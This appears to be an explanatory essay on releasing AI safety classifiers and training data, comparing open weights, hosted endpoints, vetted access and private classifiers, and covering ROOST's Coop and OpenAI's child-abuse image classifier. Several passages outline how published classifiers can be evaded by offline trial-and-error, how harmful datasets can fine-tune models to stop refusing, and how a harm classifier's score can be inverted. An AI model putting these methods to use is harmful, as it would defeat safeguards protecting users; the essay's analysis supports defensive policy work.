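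Developers who also want a helpfulness score can get one from a different set of releases. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024) is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The licence requires only attribution, so companies can use the data commercially. BeaverTails has many more helpfulness rankings, but their licence forbids commercial use, and the annotators were told to ignore whether an answer was correct.

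Qwen's hybrid reward combined Qwen's own harm and refusal labels with a helpfulness score from a model trained on HelpSteer2, a set of ratings that Nvidia paid for. Anyone can now build a similar reward from Qwen3Guard or WildGuard and a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, as long as the reward model's licence allows it.

Nvidia followed the dataset with *HelpSteer3* (2025), which has more than 40,000 human comparisons and covers more programming, science and non-English languages. Nvidia returned to asking people which of two answers they prefer, so a reward model trained on this data has no natural threshold for "helpful enough".

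Most of the prompts in HelpSteer2 are ordinary requests that people sent to ChatGPT, so a reward model trained on them gets few examples of how to rank a bare refusal against an explanation when someone asks how to poison a dog. Its score may therefore be least reliable on the harmful prompts that safety training uses most. This would affect Qwen's hybrid reward.

### The case for publishing

Small developers can't easily pay for their own labels. If one judgement takes a minute, labelling 100,000 pairs three times each takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A developer who downloads BeaverTails or WildGuard's data avoids most of this work.

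Language models have made labelling cheaper, which weakens the argument somewhat. Choi and colleagues generated their specialist prompts with GPT-4o and had three other language models label them, which they describe as far cheaper than hiring experts to create the data. But people still had to approve the list of 2,646 technical terms, and the researchers had to get around GPT-4o's refusals to obtain harmful prompts. Publishing the data saves other teams from repeating that work.

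Publication also lets outsiders find errors that the developer missed or had little reason to report. Chehbouni and colleagues needed Anthropic's released preference data to show that many of its "harmless" answers were failures. When a developer releases a classifier's weights but not its training data, outsiders can measure the classifier's mistakes but often can't trace them to their source.

A published model also stays available. ROOST calls gpt-oss-safeguard a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". By contrast, Together retired its hosted moderation model in 2024, and Google plans to close its hosted Perspective API at the end of 2026. A researcher who has the weights can repeat an old test on the same model years later.

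### The case against publishing

People who want to evade a published classifier can study it on their own computers, where nobody sees their failed attempts. If 1% of the disguised versions of a harmful prompt get past the classifier, someone who tries 300 versions, with independent results, has a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%, chance of finding at least one that works. On a hosted service, the 297 or so failures might lead the provider to close the account.

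The prompt still has to work on the chat model, and the application may use a different classifier or a retrained version. Keeping the weights private doesn't stop such searches either, because scores alone are enough for some kinds. Saglam and Kalogerias, for example, used only the scores from OpenAI's moderation service to guide a chat model towards safer answers. A provider can limit how many scores each user gets, but this also makes the service less useful for research.

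Publishing harmful examples carries a separate risk, because the data that trains a classifier to recognise harmful answers can also train a chat model to produce them. More than half of the labels in BeaverTails are "unsafe". Ji and colleagues warned in their paper that someone could use the data to train a harmful assistant, and condemned any such use.

Later research confirmed that this was possible. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on data that included harmful BeaverTails pairs, and the models then gave harmful answers more often. The researchers did this to test a defence, and they counted the harmful answers with the moderation classifier that the BeaverTails group had released with the pairs.

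BeaverTails probably doesn't add much dangerous knowledge, since a weak chat model generated the answers. The main danger is that people can use it to train a stronger model to stop refusing, which gives them access to dangerous information already in that model. But people who want a chat model without refusals don't need the dataset, because "uncensored" models are publicly available. Fatehkia and colleagues used one to generate some of their training answers.

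The non-commercial licence won't deter someone who already intends to break the law, and a developer can't recall data that others have copied. One compromise is to publish the classifier and withhold the training data, as Meta, Qwen and OpenAI did. This gives small developers a working tool without releasing harmful examples. But it also prevents the kind of audit that exposed the problems in Anthropic's data. Someone can still use a harm classifier to reward harmful answers by reversing the sign of its score.

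### Free interfaces, vetted access and private classifiers

Developers have other ways to share a classifier, or can keep it to themselves:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can run it | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | gpt-oss-safeguard | anyone with suitable hardware | the policy and the model |
| Free interface | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | developers with an OpenAI account | the threshold |
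| Vetted access | OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images | approved organisations | the threshold |
| Private | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | nothing |

OpenAI's free interface suits small applications because the developer needs no graphics processor and OpenAI handles updates, but the application has to send its users' text to OpenAI. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public, licensed, user-provided and synthetic material.

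OpenAI's document also gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, measured on a test set of public data. The results range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. A developer who cares about threats can see that the service needs careful testing, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate at any threshold. OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the figures date from the model's release in September 2024.

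Anthropic has kept its Constitutional Classifiers private. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. The classifiers check both the prompt and the answer as Claude writes it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they cut the success rate of attacks on a synthetic test from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

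A rise of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. Only Anthropic can check that figure, because doing so requires both the classifiers and a sample of real traffic. Outsiders have, however, tested the defence itself. In a public contest in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of a demonstration system, even though the classifiers were secret. Every attempt went through Anthropic's servers, where the company could learn from it.

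### An image classifier for vetted organisations

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier judges images rather than a chatbot's text, but it shows what a developer can share when neither the data nor the weights can be public. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so outsiders can't assemble their own test set. Publishing the weights would let offenders check whether the classifier detects an image.

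Organisations can use OpenAI's classifier free of charge if the company approves their application. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The center also helped OpenAI build the classifier.

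In OpenAI's early internal tests, its new image classifier reduced the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system, Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same result stated differently, since finding the same number among 52% as many images makes each one $1/0.52$, or about 1.9, times as likely to be abusive.

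The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier has sections on demographic differences, tests with partners and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

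Rodriguez and colleagues call for OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement, but praise it for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products have the same fault. Camille François, a co-author of the article, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release. Her praise therefore isn't independent, although the article's figures are unflattering to OpenAI.

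The model card also gives more information about errors than some open releases do. Anyone can download Together's moderation model, but Together never published its accuracy. Developers need to know error rates to choose a classifier, and having the weights helps only if they have the data and time to measure those rates themselves.

### What ROOST adds

ROOST helps companies release these classifiers and builds the software that other organisations need to use them, but it doesn't train the classifiers itself. Before the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, it worked with OpenAI for months and tested the model on different policies. It then started a GitHub community where researchers and moderators share what they learn about open models, and planned a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face for December 2025.

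OpenAI's released gpt-oss-safeguard models use the same approach as its internal Safety Reasoner, but they are different models, and the internal one did better on OpenAI's internal test. ROOST presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a core part of OpenAI's safety system that outsiders can now study, which is only partly true because outsiders still can't inspect the classifier that OpenAI relies on.

ROOST also publishes Coop, a free program that organisations run on their own servers. It gives reviewers a queue of flagged items, records their decisions, handles appeals and sends reports to the National Center. An organisation that installs Coop therefore has the review and reporting process that OpenAI requires before granting access to its image classifier. ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that provides both review and reporting.

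Coop also displays a model card for every outside classifier it includes. Users see empty fields where the developer hasn't supplied information, which puts some pressure on developers to fill them in. ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of tools for detecting child abuse images, and in its model card OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of this kind.

ROOST argues that thousands of online services report little or no abuse because they lack suitable tools, and that without such tools, stricter laws could leave only large companies able to comply. Cost is a believable reason, but some services may also prefer not to look for abuse. The number of reports from organisations that adopt Coop would be some evidence on this, although reports can rise because detection improves, even if abuse does not increase.

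At a 2026 hackathon, some companies combined OpenAI's fast, hosted moderation endpoint with the slower, open gpt-oss-safeguard to detect grooming in text. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, describes the work in *Initiate 2026*. It says the aim was to improve accuracy and reduce human review, but gives no measurements of either.
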